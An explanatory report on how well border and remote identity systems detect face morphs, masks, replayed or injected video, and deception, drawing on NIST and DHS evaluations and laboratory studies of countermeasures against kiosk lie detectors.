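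NIST withholds its test photographs from developers so that they cannot train on them. The morphs fall into three tiers, from lowest to highest: crude ones made with tools that anyone can use, ones made automatically by researchers' software, and ones that people made with professional tools. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), an early edition of the results, reported that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88 percent of morphs at a false detection rate of 1 percent.

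The 2022 slides by Ngan and her colleagues show how detection developed after that, with results for 323 high-quality handmade morphs and more than a million genuine photographs. The table shows the share of these morphs that the best detector of each kind missed while wrongly flagging 1 percent of genuine photographs.

| Date | Best single-image detector | Best differential detector |
|---|---|---|
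| September 2019 | 100% missed | 100% missed |
| September 2021 | 98.5% missed | 100% missed |
| November 2022 | 95.4% missed | 35.7% missed |

With only 323 morphs, the last figure could be about five percentage points too high or too low by chance. The improvement is still far too large to be due to chance, but only one detector achieved it. The next best differential detector missed 97.5 percent of the same morphs.

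According to NIST, by August 2025 the best single-image detectors caught up to 100 percent of morphs at the same false detection rate if their developers had trained them on morphs from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40 percent. The best differential detectors caught 72 to 90 percent across all the morphing methods tested. In 2022 the best one caught about 64 to 91 percent on a similar range of methods, so the weakest results have improved more than the strongest.

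The gap between familiar and unfamiliar morphs was already visible in the 2020 edition, where a detector from the University of Bologna missed only 5 percent of morphs made with the university's own technique but did badly on others. A single-image detector tends to learn the traces left by a particular program, and other programs leave different ones. Scherhag and colleagues had warned about this in 2019. Researchers need thousands of morphs to train a detector, so they make them automatically, and the detector may come to rely on flaws that an attacker making a single picture would carefully remove. Even a high score on a published collection may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector will handle the morphs that a passport office receives.

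Morphs are harder to detect in paper photographs, because printing and scanning remove fine detail, including some traces of blending, and leave marks of their own. In NIST's 2020 test, most single-image detectors flagged most of the scanned photographs as morphs, including the genuine ones. A passport office that accepts paper photographs should ask for results on scanned ones, since a test on digital originals could be badly misleading.

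A differential detector usually uses face recognition to compare identities, so it depends less on how somebody made the morph. Ngan and Grother conclude that this makes it more consistent across morphing methods. But it works best with a new live photograph, which a passport office does not have if it takes applications by post. The more dependable kind of detection is therefore easiest to use at the border, when the morph is already in a genuine passport.

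### Newer methods of detection

Some recent research tries to make single-image detectors less dependent on known morphing software. At the 2026 workshop, Marija Ivanovska of the University of Ljubljana described a method called SelfMAD. Her team imitates the kinds of traces morphing leaves, without making actual morphs, and trains the detector on these imitations. Biometric Update reports that this improved performance on unfamiliar and high-quality morphs.

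Another approach, demorphing, tries to recover the hidden accomplice. In the simple geometry above, a morph m of two people a and b is roughly their average, so

b ≈ 2m − a

If the software subtracts the live traveller's face from a morph in this way, the result should look like another person. If the passport photograph is genuine, m and a show the same person, and so does the result. Real demorphing software uses a trained network, because blending photographs is more complicated than averaging vectors. Demorphing gives an investigator a picture that could help to identify the second person, whereas an ordinary detector only produces a score. NIST has added a demorphing track to its benchmark. An honest traveller who has aged or changed a lot could presumably still produce a strange-looking result, so an officer should not treat it as a photograph of a real suspect.

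Some gates record a short video, which gives a differential detector several live pictures to choose from. The detector can ignore blurred or badly lit pictures, which are a known cause of errors. A 2026 competition for such detectors drew 24 valid entries with promising results, but Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna told the workshop that researchers need more large video datasets to test them.

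### Ten morphs among a million travellers

Mei Ngan of NIST told the workshop that the best detectors were very close to being useful in practice. She cited a leading differential detector that catches roughly 72 percent of morphs and wrongly flags one genuine photograph in a hundred. Whether that is good enough depends on how many morphs there are, which nobody knows. Ngan and Grother say the number is hard to estimate without detection technology, since the known cases were found through ordinary border and immigration work.

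Suppose that 1,000,000 travellers pass through a set of gates and 10 of them carry a passport with a morph. The detector catches about 7 of the 10. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 honest people. In general, if p is the share of travellers with a morph, d the share of morphs caught and f the share of genuine photographs flagged, the chance that an alarm is real is

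pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With these numbers, about 1 alarm in 1,400 is real. An officer checking the alarms in random order would question hundreds of innocent people before finding a morph, and would probably stop trusting the detector long before that. If one traveller in 1,000 carried a morph, about 1 alarm in 15 would be real, and the detector would be well worth using.

Raising the detector's threshold to get a false detection rate of 0.1 percent would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to 1,000. But in November 2022 the leading differential detector missed every morph at that rate, compared with between 9 and 36 percent of them at a rate of 1 percent. Later detectors may do better at 0.1 percent, and a buyer should ask for that figure, because the result at 1 percent does not predict it. For half of all alarms in the example to be real, the detector would have to catch as many morphs as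 before while flagging only about 7 genuine photographs in a million.

NIST argues for a high threshold because a detector can be worth having without catching most morphs. Ngan and colleagues wrote in the 2020 edition that software with no false detections would be better than no detector, even if it missed many morphs. If it caught only two of the ten in the example and never flagged an honest traveller, officers would find two fraudulent passports they would otherwise have missed, at little expense.

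Ngan also suggests running detectors in the background and investigating the alarms afterwards. Travellers do not have to wait, and staff can start with the highest scores rather than taking alarms as they come. But a person with a morph will already have crossed the border, although the agency could cancel the passport or stop him next time. Such a trial could also provide the missing evidence about how common morphs are, but only if it is large. In the example, a random sample of 500 alarms would contain 0.36 morphs on average, so investigators would most likely find none and might wrongly conclude that the problem does not exist.

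An agency can also reduce false alarms by checking fewer people. Ngan and Grother suggest that a gate might skip morph detection for passports from countries where staff take the photographs under supervision. If 40 percent of travellers in the example held such passports, false alarms would fall from 10,000 to about 6,000, and the gate would miss very few additional morphs as long as those countries' procedures were secure.

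### Investigating an alarm

Further evidence can separate most false alarms from real ones. At the border, Ngan and Grother recommend that an officer take a new, high-quality photograph of the traveller and compare the passport photograph, the gate photograph and the new one. The two taken that day should score highest against each other. If the passport is fairly recent and its photograph scores much lower against the new one than two pictures of the same person normally do, the passport photograph may be a morph. Ageing, injury or surgery can also lower the score, so a low score does not prove fraud.

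The officer can also look for a scar, a mole or an unusual ear that appears in only one of the photographs. Such features should be permanent, so a difference needs an explanation. Fingerprints or iris images, if the passport stores them, are stronger evidence because officials usually collect them in person, leaving the applicant little chance to manipulate them.

A passport office has no live traveller to compare with the new photograph, but it may have earlier photographs of the applicant. Staff can compare the new photograph with these and search for matches across the office's whole collection. An honest renewal should match the applicant's earlier photographs with very high scores. A morph should match photographs of one or both of the people in it, with scores that are high but lower than usual. Two different names at the top of the results would be a strong warning. NIST's 2022 slides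 describe this method as promising for renewals but ineffective for first applications when neither person is in the database. A practical advantage is that many passport offices already own the search software.

If several of these checks point to a morph, Ngan and Grother advise the office to reject the application, keep the documents as possible evidence and ask the applicant to have a new photograph taken at a trusted site. An honest applicant who is wrongly flagged loses some time but still gets a passport, so an office can tolerate more false alarms than a busy gate can.

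### Whether people notice morphs

Officials have found morphs in genuine passports, so human checks work some of the time, but experiments suggest that they are unreliable. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde told the 2026 workshop about a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of morphs made equally from both faces as a match for the fraudster. Telling them what morphs were improved the result by only 10 percent, according to Biometric Update, which could mean that acceptance fell from about 67 percent to either 57 or 60 percent. Accounts of such experiments differ on how much a warning helps, so an agency cannot assume that a short briefing is either useless or sufficient.

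Robertson also reported that people whose jobs involve checking faces did no better than the public, which agrees with the Sydney experiments. He recommends choosing super-recognisers for these jobs. They would probably reject more morphs, though their success in ordinary face matching does not show how many more.

The official who takes the application has a harder task than the participants in these experiments, because the applicant is usually the accomplice, who does resemble the blended photograph. Ferrara and Franco note that a typical printed passport photograph measures only 3.5 by 4.5 centimetres and that printing and scanning hide small flaws. At the border, an officer can compare the photograph with the other person in the blend, but has little time and may already know that the software accepted the match.

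Training might be more useful when examiners can enlarge a picture and have time to study it. The Norwegian ID Centre has developed a course on morphs for government staff. In 2024, Grother and colleagues listed as an open question which signs successful examiners use and whether others can learn them. Visible flaws also change with the morphing method, so an examiner who has learned to spot double edges around the iris may find none in a morph made by a newer method.

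### Taking the photograph under supervision

Most of these difficulties arise because applicants in many countries supply their own photographs. If an official takes the picture and sends it directly to the passport system, the applicant cannot replace it with a morph. Ngan called this the most effective defence when NIST published its guidelines in August 2025. The presentation by Grother and colleagues lists Norway and Sweden as already doing this in 2024, and Germany as planning to start in 2025.

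Ngan and Grother warn that supervised capture can be expensive and inconvenient, and that some applicants would have to travel a long way. If a country handles 3 million applications a year and staff spend five extra minutes on each, the extra work would take 250,000 hours, or roughly 150 full-time employees, before the expense of cameras and rooms. This burden would fall mostly on honest people. Detection burdens only the honest people it wrongly flags, but it still misses some morphs.

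Cheaper arrangements offer part of the protection. Trained and vetted photographers at post offices or town halls can take the pictures and send them straight to the passport office, which saves applicants a longer journey. Grother and colleagues name Finland and France as countries that use certified photographers. This moves the risk to the photographers, who could make mistakes or take bribes. Another option is a secure photo booth that sends the picture directly and does not let anyone upload a different one. A booth without staff needs reliable presentation attack detection, because somebody could hold up a screen showing a morph instead of his own face.

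No country can solve the problem alone, because each accepts passports from many others. Grother and colleagues say that all countries would have to adopt supervised capture for it to work, and Ferrara and Franco think such universal adoption is very unlikely. Each country that adopts it still makes the attack harder, because the accomplice has to be a citizen of a country that has not adopted it.

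Passports already in circulation will remain a risk for years. If they are valid for ten years and people renew them at an even rate, half of those issued before a change would still be in use five years later. Taking the new photograph under supervision at renewal would normally replace a morph with a picture of one person, so two people could no longer share the passport. But either of them could match the old photograph, so the office should also compare the applicant with any earlier pictures and other records before deciding whose passport it is renewing.

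## Independent tests of mask, replay and video-injection detection

Unstaffed photo booths, automated gates and phone apps cannot rely on an official to see who is in front of the camera. Comparing faces does not solve this, because a good photograph of the passport's owner, held up to the camera, matches the passport very well. These systems therefore need presentation attack detection (PAD), and two US government bodies have published large tests of it since 2023.

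### What a detector can look for

One clue is texture. A print consists of ink dots, a screen has a grid of pixels that can leave ripples in a picture of it, and a mask may lack pores and fine wrinkles. Depth helps too, since paper and screens are flat, whereas the tip of a nose is several centimetres nearer the camera than the ears. Skin also reflects light differently from paper, glass or silicone, especially in the near infrared. A living face blinks and makes small movements. The system can also ask the user to turn his head, or flash coloured light and check that the colours appear on his face.

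Most attacks reproduce some of these features. A face in a video can blink, and a mask has depth and turns with its wearer. Detectors therefore combine clues, but the equipment limits which ones they can use. Passive software examines a picture or video that a camera has already taken, while active systems require the user to do something. A dedicated sensor can record near-infrared light or measure depth directly by timing how long light takes to return from the face.

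Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* that software must work without presentation attack detection (PAD) hardware when the picture comes from an ordinary camera, such as one in a shop that takes passport photographs. Some countries' border control points also lack PAD hardware, and a remote server checks only the picture.

### Proof that the picture came from a camera

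An injection attack bypasses the camera. If the attacker injects an unaltered recording of the passport owner, the video shows real skin, depth and movement, with no mask or screen for a detector to find. Ngan and colleagues add that, on a personal device, it is hard to tell a physical camera from a virtual one, which is software that apps treat as a camera.

The defence is to require evidence that a real camera has just taken the picture. In device attestation, a phone uses a secret key stored in its hardware to sign a statement that the phone and the app are unmodified. The server can include a new random number in each request so that an old signed reply won't work. Prompts to turn the head also help against old recordings, but less against live face-swapping software, because the swapped face turns with the attacker.

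A valid attestation signature shows which device took the picture but not what was in front of the lens, so an attacker can still hold a screen up to a genuine camera. A remote service therefore needs both injection detection and presentation attack detection (PAD).

NIST finalised US federal guidelines for remote identity checks in July 2025. According to Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, the guidelines require analysis of the media for signs of forgery and technical controls that increase confidence in the sensor. They also recommend device attestation. The guidelines apply to organisations that issue digital credentials, so a border agency would have to adopt similar rules for its own apps.

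### NIST's test of passive software

The usual baseline is NIST's 2023 evaluation by Ngan and colleagues, which covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers. NIST ran them on about 20,000 pictures of attacks and 21,000 genuine pictures. The pictures were mostly stills, and the developers had never seen them. NIST tested all 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation and 27 of them on detecting concealment as well. There were nine types of attack, five of which NIST used for impersonation. The report describes only the types that several developers' algorithms detected well, so an attacker cannot use it to find out which type works best.

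The test used two error rates from the ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that a detector misses, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it wrongly flags. The table shows the APCER of the best and the tenth-best algorithm for each attack type used in both tests, with thresholds that flagged 1 percent of genuine pictures.

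| Attack type | Impersonation, best | Impersonation, tenth | Concealment, best | Concealment, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 51% |
| Photograph or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 6% | 83% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 5% | 68% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 1.2% | 42% | 14% | 84% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 7% | 47% | 13% | 55% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 13% | 59% | 62% | 90% |

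Different algorithms lead in different rows, so no single product matches the whole "best" column. In NIST's announcement of the results, Ngan said that some developers' algorithms could catch two or three types but none caught them all. The tenth-best algorithm is also well above the middle of the field, so a typical one did no better than these figures and probably did much worse on the harder types.

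The first two rows come from the same 1,417 pictures. For the second row, the pictures were zoomed in until the edges of the print or tablet and the hands holding it were out of view. Error rates rose for every algorithm, in some cases sharply, which suggests that the software relied partly on what surrounded the face.

The silicone masks covered the whole head, like the one a passenger wore on a flight in 2010. Several algorithms caught nearly all of them when detecting impersonation, but far fewer algorithms did so when detecting concealment. Ngan and colleagues found this difference across attack types in general. Detecting concealment is a broader task because the algorithm has to flag anything that hides a face. The best algorithm caught all the ordinary medical and fabric masks, but the tenth-best missed half of them.

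At a stricter setting that caught 99 percent of the type 4 impersonations, the best algorithm had to flag 20 percent of genuine pictures. At an airport with 10,000 honest passengers a day, that would send 2,000 people to an officer. Ngan and colleagues expect operators of automated gates to limit false alarms instead, since attacks there are rare, so the table better reflects how a gate would run.

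When NIST added up the scores of four of the better algorithms, the combined score did better than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation and most types of concealment, evidently because the four made partly different mistakes. But NIST picked them after seeing their results, so an agency that has to choose in advance may gain less. Some algorithms also did much better with video than with stills. To catch 99 percent of impersonations, one had to flag 19 percent of genuine stills but only 2 percent of genuine videos. Other algorithms did no better with video, and the comparison used only 79 attacks.

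The evaluation did not cover injection attacks, dedicated sensors or systems that prompt the user. It is also from 2023, and both detectors and attacks have changed since. In its review of earlier evaluations, *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) lists it as NIST's test of commercial passive software and mentions no later round. More recent evidence comes mainly from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

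### The Homeland Security tests

DHS tests remote identity checks, in which a person uses a phone to photograph an identity document and then their own face. Its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration had separate tracks for documents, face comparison and PAD. The PAD track covered 21 systems with 600 tests by genuine users, 1,200 attacks and three phone platforms, according to *IDLive® Face*, a product page from ID R&D, one of the participants. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that the company's passive system detected every attack and met the usability limit, a BPCER of 3 percent, on multiple phones.

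Staff had supervised the photography for the passive systems and made sure the light was good. In a DHS-sponsored study, Howard and colleagues examined what happens without that help. In September 2024 they photographed 634 volunteers with three phones and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1 percent of genuine users. Some pictures were taken in a booth with office lighting and a member of staff, some in the same booth in near darkness, and some by volunteers using an app on their own in good light.

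| Conditions | Systems that rejected under 3% of genuine users on every phone |
|---|---|
| Office light, staff present | 7 of 9 |
| Good light, volunteer alone | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, staff present | 1 of 9 |

One system rejected no genuine users in office light but 66 percent of them in low light on one of the phones. The experiment included no attacks, so it did not directly measure how lighting affects security, but Howard and colleagues point out an indirect effect. Because nearly all users are honest, false rejections can lead to thousands of complaints, and an operator may respond by loosening the detector for everyone, which lets more attacks through even in good light.

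DHS followed the Demonstration with the Remote Identity Validation Rally of 2025. This time it set two levels for each measure, a threshold for good performance and a stricter goal. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports results for six active and 12 passive PAD systems. Eight of the passive systems met at least the threshold for genuine users, but only one met it for attacks, so most were convenient enough for genuine users but not secure enough against attacks. Among the active systems, two met the threshold for genuine users and three met it for attacks.

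The best passive system missed 1.7 percent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users. Several other passive systems missed at least 80 percent of attacks under their worst combination of phone and attack type, and one missed all of them. Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* reports that the median system detected 53 percent of attempts using the attack type that worked best overall. Attackers can choose their method, so this figure is a better guide to security than an average over all attack types.

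One active system stopped every attack, the headline result of its developer's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). The system also rejected about 6 percent of genuine users, just over the 5 percent threshold. Even 5 percent would be hard to accept at a busy gate, where 10,000 honest passengers a day would trigger 500 false alarms.

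Face comparison did much better, with the systems rejecting 99.99 percent of impostors in more than 7.8 million attempts. But Biometric Update reports that the median system wrongly accepted impostors about 11 times as often when they shared the document holder's demographic traits, and only seven of 16 systems kept such errors at an acceptable level. This agrees with the earlier calculation about smugglers who choose among many passports.

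### Fake documents in front of a phone

The document results, published in February 2026, were the worst of the three. DHS had kept the earlier Demonstration's document results private after finding high error rates. For the Rally, it photographed more than 2,000 genuine American identity cards from volunteers and more than 1,900 fakes from its own investigators and analysts. Biometric Update's *Inside DHS's RIVR* reports that Arun Vemury, the DHS adviser in charge, himself found many of the fakes hard to tell from genuine cards.

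DHS set a threshold of 10 percent and a goal of 1 percent for three error rates: failures to process a card, rejections of genuine cards and acceptances of fakes. Only one of the seven systems met all three thresholds. It had no processing failures, rejected 3.15 percent of genuine cards and accepted 0.88 percent of fakes. The other six accepted between 5.7 and 76.7 percent of fakes in their worst conditions. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* notes that one system rejected more than 97 percent of genuine cards yet accepted over 10 percent of fakes.

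If a system crashed on a fake, DHS counted the fake as detected, because the person holding it would not have got through. A system that crashed on every card would therefore appear to catch every fake. Its failure would show up only in the other two error rates, so a buyer needs to consider all three rates together.

The weak results also made the process inconvenient for genuine users. Their median success rates were 79 percent for document checks, 96 percent for PAD and 99 percent for face comparison. Multiplied together, these rates give 75 percent, which fits the department's finding that about one genuine user in four failed to complete all the steps.

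American identity cards have no chip with a digital signature, and a phone camera cannot detect the ultraviolet and infrared features that a border officer's equipment can check. A passport is easier to verify if the app can read its chip. The second Rally, which DHS announced in September 2026, adds international passports but still tests the printed page, because an impostor might present a passport whose chip does not work. A border gate can refer that traveller to an officer, but a remote service has to rely on the picture or reject the traveller.

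The new round also includes selfies taken in low light. A separate track tests detection of deepfakes (computer-generated or altered pictures and videos of people). Participants in that track will each contribute 1,000 deepfakes that their own software catches but other detectors may miss. PAD testing will continue into 2027. DHS still withholds the companies' names unless they choose to reveal them, but it plans to publish names by default from the third Rally.

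### What a certificate covers

Many vendors advertise that a laboratory has tested their product under ISO/IEC 30107-3. The standard defines error rates and how to measure and report them, but it sets no pass mark. The laboratory or certification scheme decides how many attempts to make, which attack types to include and how many successful attacks to allow, so two products with the same claim may have faced very different tests. In *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta*, Paravision contrasts a laboratory that tests one vendor at a time with the Rally, which compares many under the same conditions. The distinction is sound, although Paravision has an interest in drawing it because it supplied the best passive system in the Rally.

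Even a perfect laboratory result leaves room for failure. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent. The chance of no successes in n attempts is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if 150 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A laboratory would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower that limit to 0.1 percent.

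The limit applies only to the attack types tried. If 150 attempts are spread evenly over six types, each type gets only 25, and the true rate for any one type could be as high as 11 percent. Attempts may also not be independent. If a laboratory uses ten masks 15 times each, and a given mask either always works or never does, it has made only ten independent observations, and up to about 26 percent of such masks could succeed.

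A newer European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099 from 2024, covers the testing of injection attack detection. It distinguishes between what the attacker injects, such as a deepfake, and how he gets it into the data stream. A product may stop a video injected by one route and accept the same video by another, so a certificate covers only the combinations tested. The certificate can also go out of date when the vendor changes the app or the phone's operating system gets a new version. Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium said in early 2026 that injection attack detection and standards-based tests of it were still maturing, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*. When DHS announced its deepfake track, it had not yet specified whether the track would include injection.

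All these tests use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker looks for one outside the set. Suppose a detector stops every attack of nine types but misses 60 percent of attacks of a tenth type. A test of the nine would show no errors, and a test with equal numbers of all ten would show an average error rate of 6 percent. An attacker who finds the tenth type, which might be a new kind of mask or one of the computed accessories described earlier, would succeed 60 percent of the time. DHS plans to update its attacks regularly, which should make it harder for developers to prepare for a known list. A buyer can go further and pay testers to look for new attacks on the particular product, with time to adapt when the first ones fail.

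### A gate and a phone at home

The DHS results come from phones, so they are a poor estimate of how often a mask or a screen would get past an airport gate. A gate has a fixed camera and steady light, and the agency can install depth or infrared sensors. Staff nearby may notice a mask or a raised tablet. An attacker would need access to the agency's equipment to inject a video.

Someone at home controls the conditions and may be able to try again, as with the computed attacks described earlier. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a survey, notes that attacks there are also cheap. An attack that works 2 percent of the time would almost always fail at a gate, but someone who could make 50 independent attempts at home would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of three attempts would reduce that to about 6 percent, if the person could not start again with a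 new account or phone.

The difference matters more as border and passport agencies move parts of their checks onto phones. Biometric Update notes that travellers increasingly register in advance through mobile apps, which makes the Rally relevant to border control. Its article *US passport photo plan points to new layer of remote biometric verification* reports that the US State Department also plans to let people apply for passports almost entirely online and take the photograph at home. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the system would verify the applicant's face through a phone or computer camera, but did not say whether it would include PAD.

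A mistake at that stage can last as long as the passport. If the system accepts an injected picture or a morph, a traveller who resembles it can later present his own uncovered face at even the best-equipped gate, and the gate's PAD will correctly detect no attack.

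## Experiments on automated deception detection and deliberate countermeasures

A smuggler who travels undisguised on his own passport could pass every check described so far, even with drugs in his suitcase. Border officers try to catch such people by asking questions and watching how they answer, as Diana Dean did with Ahmed Ressam. Researchers in Europe and the United States have tried to automate this, and some have tested whether people can learn to fool the resulting systems.

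### What lying might change

Automated deception detection relies on the assumption that lying changes a person's state of mind and that the body shows it. *A Systems Approach to Countermeasures in Credibility Assessment Interviews*, by Twyman, Schuetzler and colleagues, outlines a 1981 theory that lists four causes of such signs: arousal, negative emotion, mental effort and attempts to control one's behaviour. A liar's pupils may widen, voice may rise and body may stiffen. The predictions can conflict, because stress should make a liar fidget more, while trying to look calm should reduce movement.

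The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warns that many social and psychological factors influence bodily measurements. An honest person who fears a false accusation may therefore look like a liar, and a liar may be able to use the same factors to disguise his reactions.

To train a classifier, developers need recordings of people they know are lying or telling the truth. Few such recordings come from borders, because nobody knows which travellers lied and got away with it. Developers therefore ask volunteers to stage lies, cut the recordings into short pieces, label each piece as truthful or deceptive, and adjust a neural network until its output agrees with the labels.

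### iBorderCtrl

According to Minkin and Brandner's *Borderline decisions?*, the EU funded the development and testing of iBorderCtrl between 2016 and 2019. Meyer's *AI Lie Detector?* (2018) describes the system's two stages. Before leaving home, travellers would upload their passports, visas and proof of funds and answer questions from a computer-animated border guard, while software analysed their faces through the webcam. At the border, those the system rated as risky would face further checks.

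*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) explains how an early version of the lie detector was trained. Each of the 32 participants packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions about themselves, a friend or relative, and what was in the case. Fifteen told the truth. The other 17 had a false identity and an invented relative, and their cases contained a forbidden item, such as soap powder that stood in for drugs. A still picture of a uniformed guard asked the questions in a synthetic voice, and a researcher in the background decided when to move to the next question.

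The software followed 38 features, mostly of the face and eyes, such as whether the left eye was half closed. It summarised each second of video as 38 numbers, and a network gave that second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer that lasted n usable seconds was the average:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The system classified an answer as deceptive if D was at least 0.05 and as truthful if D was at most −0.05. It left answers in between unclassified.

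O'Shea and colleagues left the network to find useful combinations of movements by itself because they accept the criticism that no single sign, such as averted eyes, reliably reveals a lie. This avoids relying on a psychologist's mistaken theory, but the network can use any difference between the truthful and deceptive groups, whether or not lying caused it.

In the first test, the best network classified about 97 percent of the one-second pieces correctly. However, its training data included other pieces of the same people's interviews, so it could have learned how each person looked and which group he belonged to. At a border, nearly every traveller would be new to the system. For the second test, O'Shea and colleagues trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one liar and one truthful person. They did this nine times, and average accuracy fell to 74 percent for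 liars and 76 percent for truthful people.

Individual results varied widely around those averages. The network was right about one liar only 10 percent of the time and about five others every time. A rough calculation from the nine pairs puts the true average between 61 and 89 percent, so the network probably did better than guessing, but by an uncertain margin.

The groups also differed in sex and ethnicity. Seven of the ten women were liars, compared with ten of the 22 men. Classifying every woman as a liar and every man as truthful would have been correct for 19 of the 32 participants, or 59 percent. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that these imbalances might have affected the results, and they planned to collect more data.

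*AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (Warin, 2019) describes a larger trial that followed. For nine months, travellers could volunteer for an interview with the virtual guard before crossing from Serbia into Hungary, Russia into Latvia or North Macedonia into Greece. A reporter for The Intercept (2019) tried the system and got a false positive. This is weak evidence about its accuracy, because one such result would not be surprising if the system wrongly flagged a quarter of honest people, as it did in the laboratory.

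The trial should have provided much better evidence, but outsiders had trouble obtaining it. The Intercept reported that researchers who asked for project documents received hundreds of pages, many completely blacked out. By December 2019 the European Commission faced a lawsuit for letting the developers keep their methods and results secret. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, accused the Commission of withholding information about accuracy and bias. According to the trade website Airport Technology, the Commission replied that iBorderCtrl was a research project that had never included plans to pilot or deploy a working system. The website points out that this does not explain why the results remained unpublished.

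### The Arizona kiosks

Researchers at the University of Arizona developed AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time), a kiosk with an animated interviewer. O'Shea and colleagues cite a series of experiments with such interviewers, in the last of which participants tried to smuggle a mock bomb past one. They take the series as evidence that an animated figure can provoke signs of deception. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) mentions trials of AVATAR at the southern US border and, in 2012, with EU border guards, but little is known about the outcomes.

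Laboratory work from the same university is easier to assess. *Autonomous Scientifically Controlled Screening Systems for Detecting Information Purposely Concealed by Individuals* (Twyman, Lowry and colleagues, 2014) describes a kiosk built around the concealed information test, which psychologists developed in the late 1950s. The test looks for signs of recognition. For example, if police know which door a burglar forced, they can show a suspect pictures of five doors and see whether he reacts more strongly to the right one. An innocent person would have no reason to. Each person's reactions to the other pictures serve as his baseline, so someone who is nervous throughout should not look guilty.

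In their study of countermeasures, Twyman, Schuetzler and colleagues used a similar kiosk to screen 175 business students, 18 of whom they later excluded. About a fifth of the students carried a bag of harmless items. The others built a mock bomb, hid it in a bag and tried to take it through a checkpoint. They were promised $20 if they aroused no suspicion. The kiosk showed five slides of forbidden items, one of which pictured a bomb, and asked for each one whether the student was carrying any of the items. It showed the full set four times in varying order while sensors recorded pupil size, body movement and voice.

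One group of smugglers had no training. Three other groups watched a video that explained the sensors and taught one group a mental technique, another a physical technique, and the third both of these plus several others. The table shows how much each group's reaction to the slide with the bomb differed from the innocent students' reaction. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much a person's reactions normally vary.

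| Smugglers' training | Pupil size | Body movement | Highest voice pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.61 | −0.08 | +0.30 |
| Mental | +0.84 | −0.10 | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Physical | +0.64 | −0.20 | +0.35 |
| Combined | +1.02 | −0.06 | +0.20 (not significant) |

Smugglers' pupils widened and their bodies stiffened when they saw the bomb, regardless of their training. The pupil reaction was strongest in the group that combined all the techniques, and those who used only the physical technique stiffened most. Twyman and colleagues suggest that such patterns could reveal that someone is using a countermeasure.

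They also conclude that mental techniques can defeat the voice signal, but the evidence is thin. The effect fell only from 0.30 to 0.24, which could easily be chance. They tried three measures of pitch and kept the one that gave a significant result. Even that measure did not behave as the theory predicted. The untrained smugglers' pitch hardly changed when they saw the bomb, and most of the difference came from a drop in the innocent students' pitch.

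Even when smugglers and innocent people react differently on average, a cut-off can misclassify many individuals. If reactions follow a normal distribution and the two groups' averages are 0.61 standard deviations apart, a cut-off halfway between them classifies only 62 percent of single reactions correctly. Averaging four independent reactions raises this to 73 percent. Combining different signals could help further, and Twyman and colleagues argue that a liar cannot control many of them at once.

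*Robustness of Multiple Indicators in Automated Screening Systems for Deception Detection* (2015) tested this idea more fully. When nobody used countermeasures, the best of several statistical models classified 90 percent of participants correctly, though the researchers doubted that the same model would perform best if the study were repeated. They concluded that more signals could improve accuracy, but only if the software could compensate for people's attempts to defeat it.

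The students had only a few minutes to practise techniques that researchers had mostly developed against the polygraph. Twyman and colleagues accept that a highly motivated person would train longer and might find techniques better suited to these sensors. The kiosk's designers also had an advantage over a border agency because they knew what the smugglers were carrying. An agency would have to show pictures of everything it wanted to find, and a courier who did not know what was in his bag would have nothing to recognise.

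### Polygraphs and brain waves

Experience with older lie detectors suggests what might happen once people have more time to adapt. A polygraph records blood pressure, breathing and skin conductance while an examiner asks questions. A review by Twyman, Schuetzler and colleagues reports that researchers have repeatedly shown that mental and physical techniques can reduce its accuracy. Most of these techniques change a person's reactions to the harmless questions so that the reaction to the important one no longer stands out.

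Countermeasures sometimes fail. In one experiment, a mental technique made liars easier or harder to detect depending on when they used it. In another, extra sensors that measured muscle activity detected 90 percent of the people who used physical techniques. Mental techniques leave no muscle movement for such sensors to measure.

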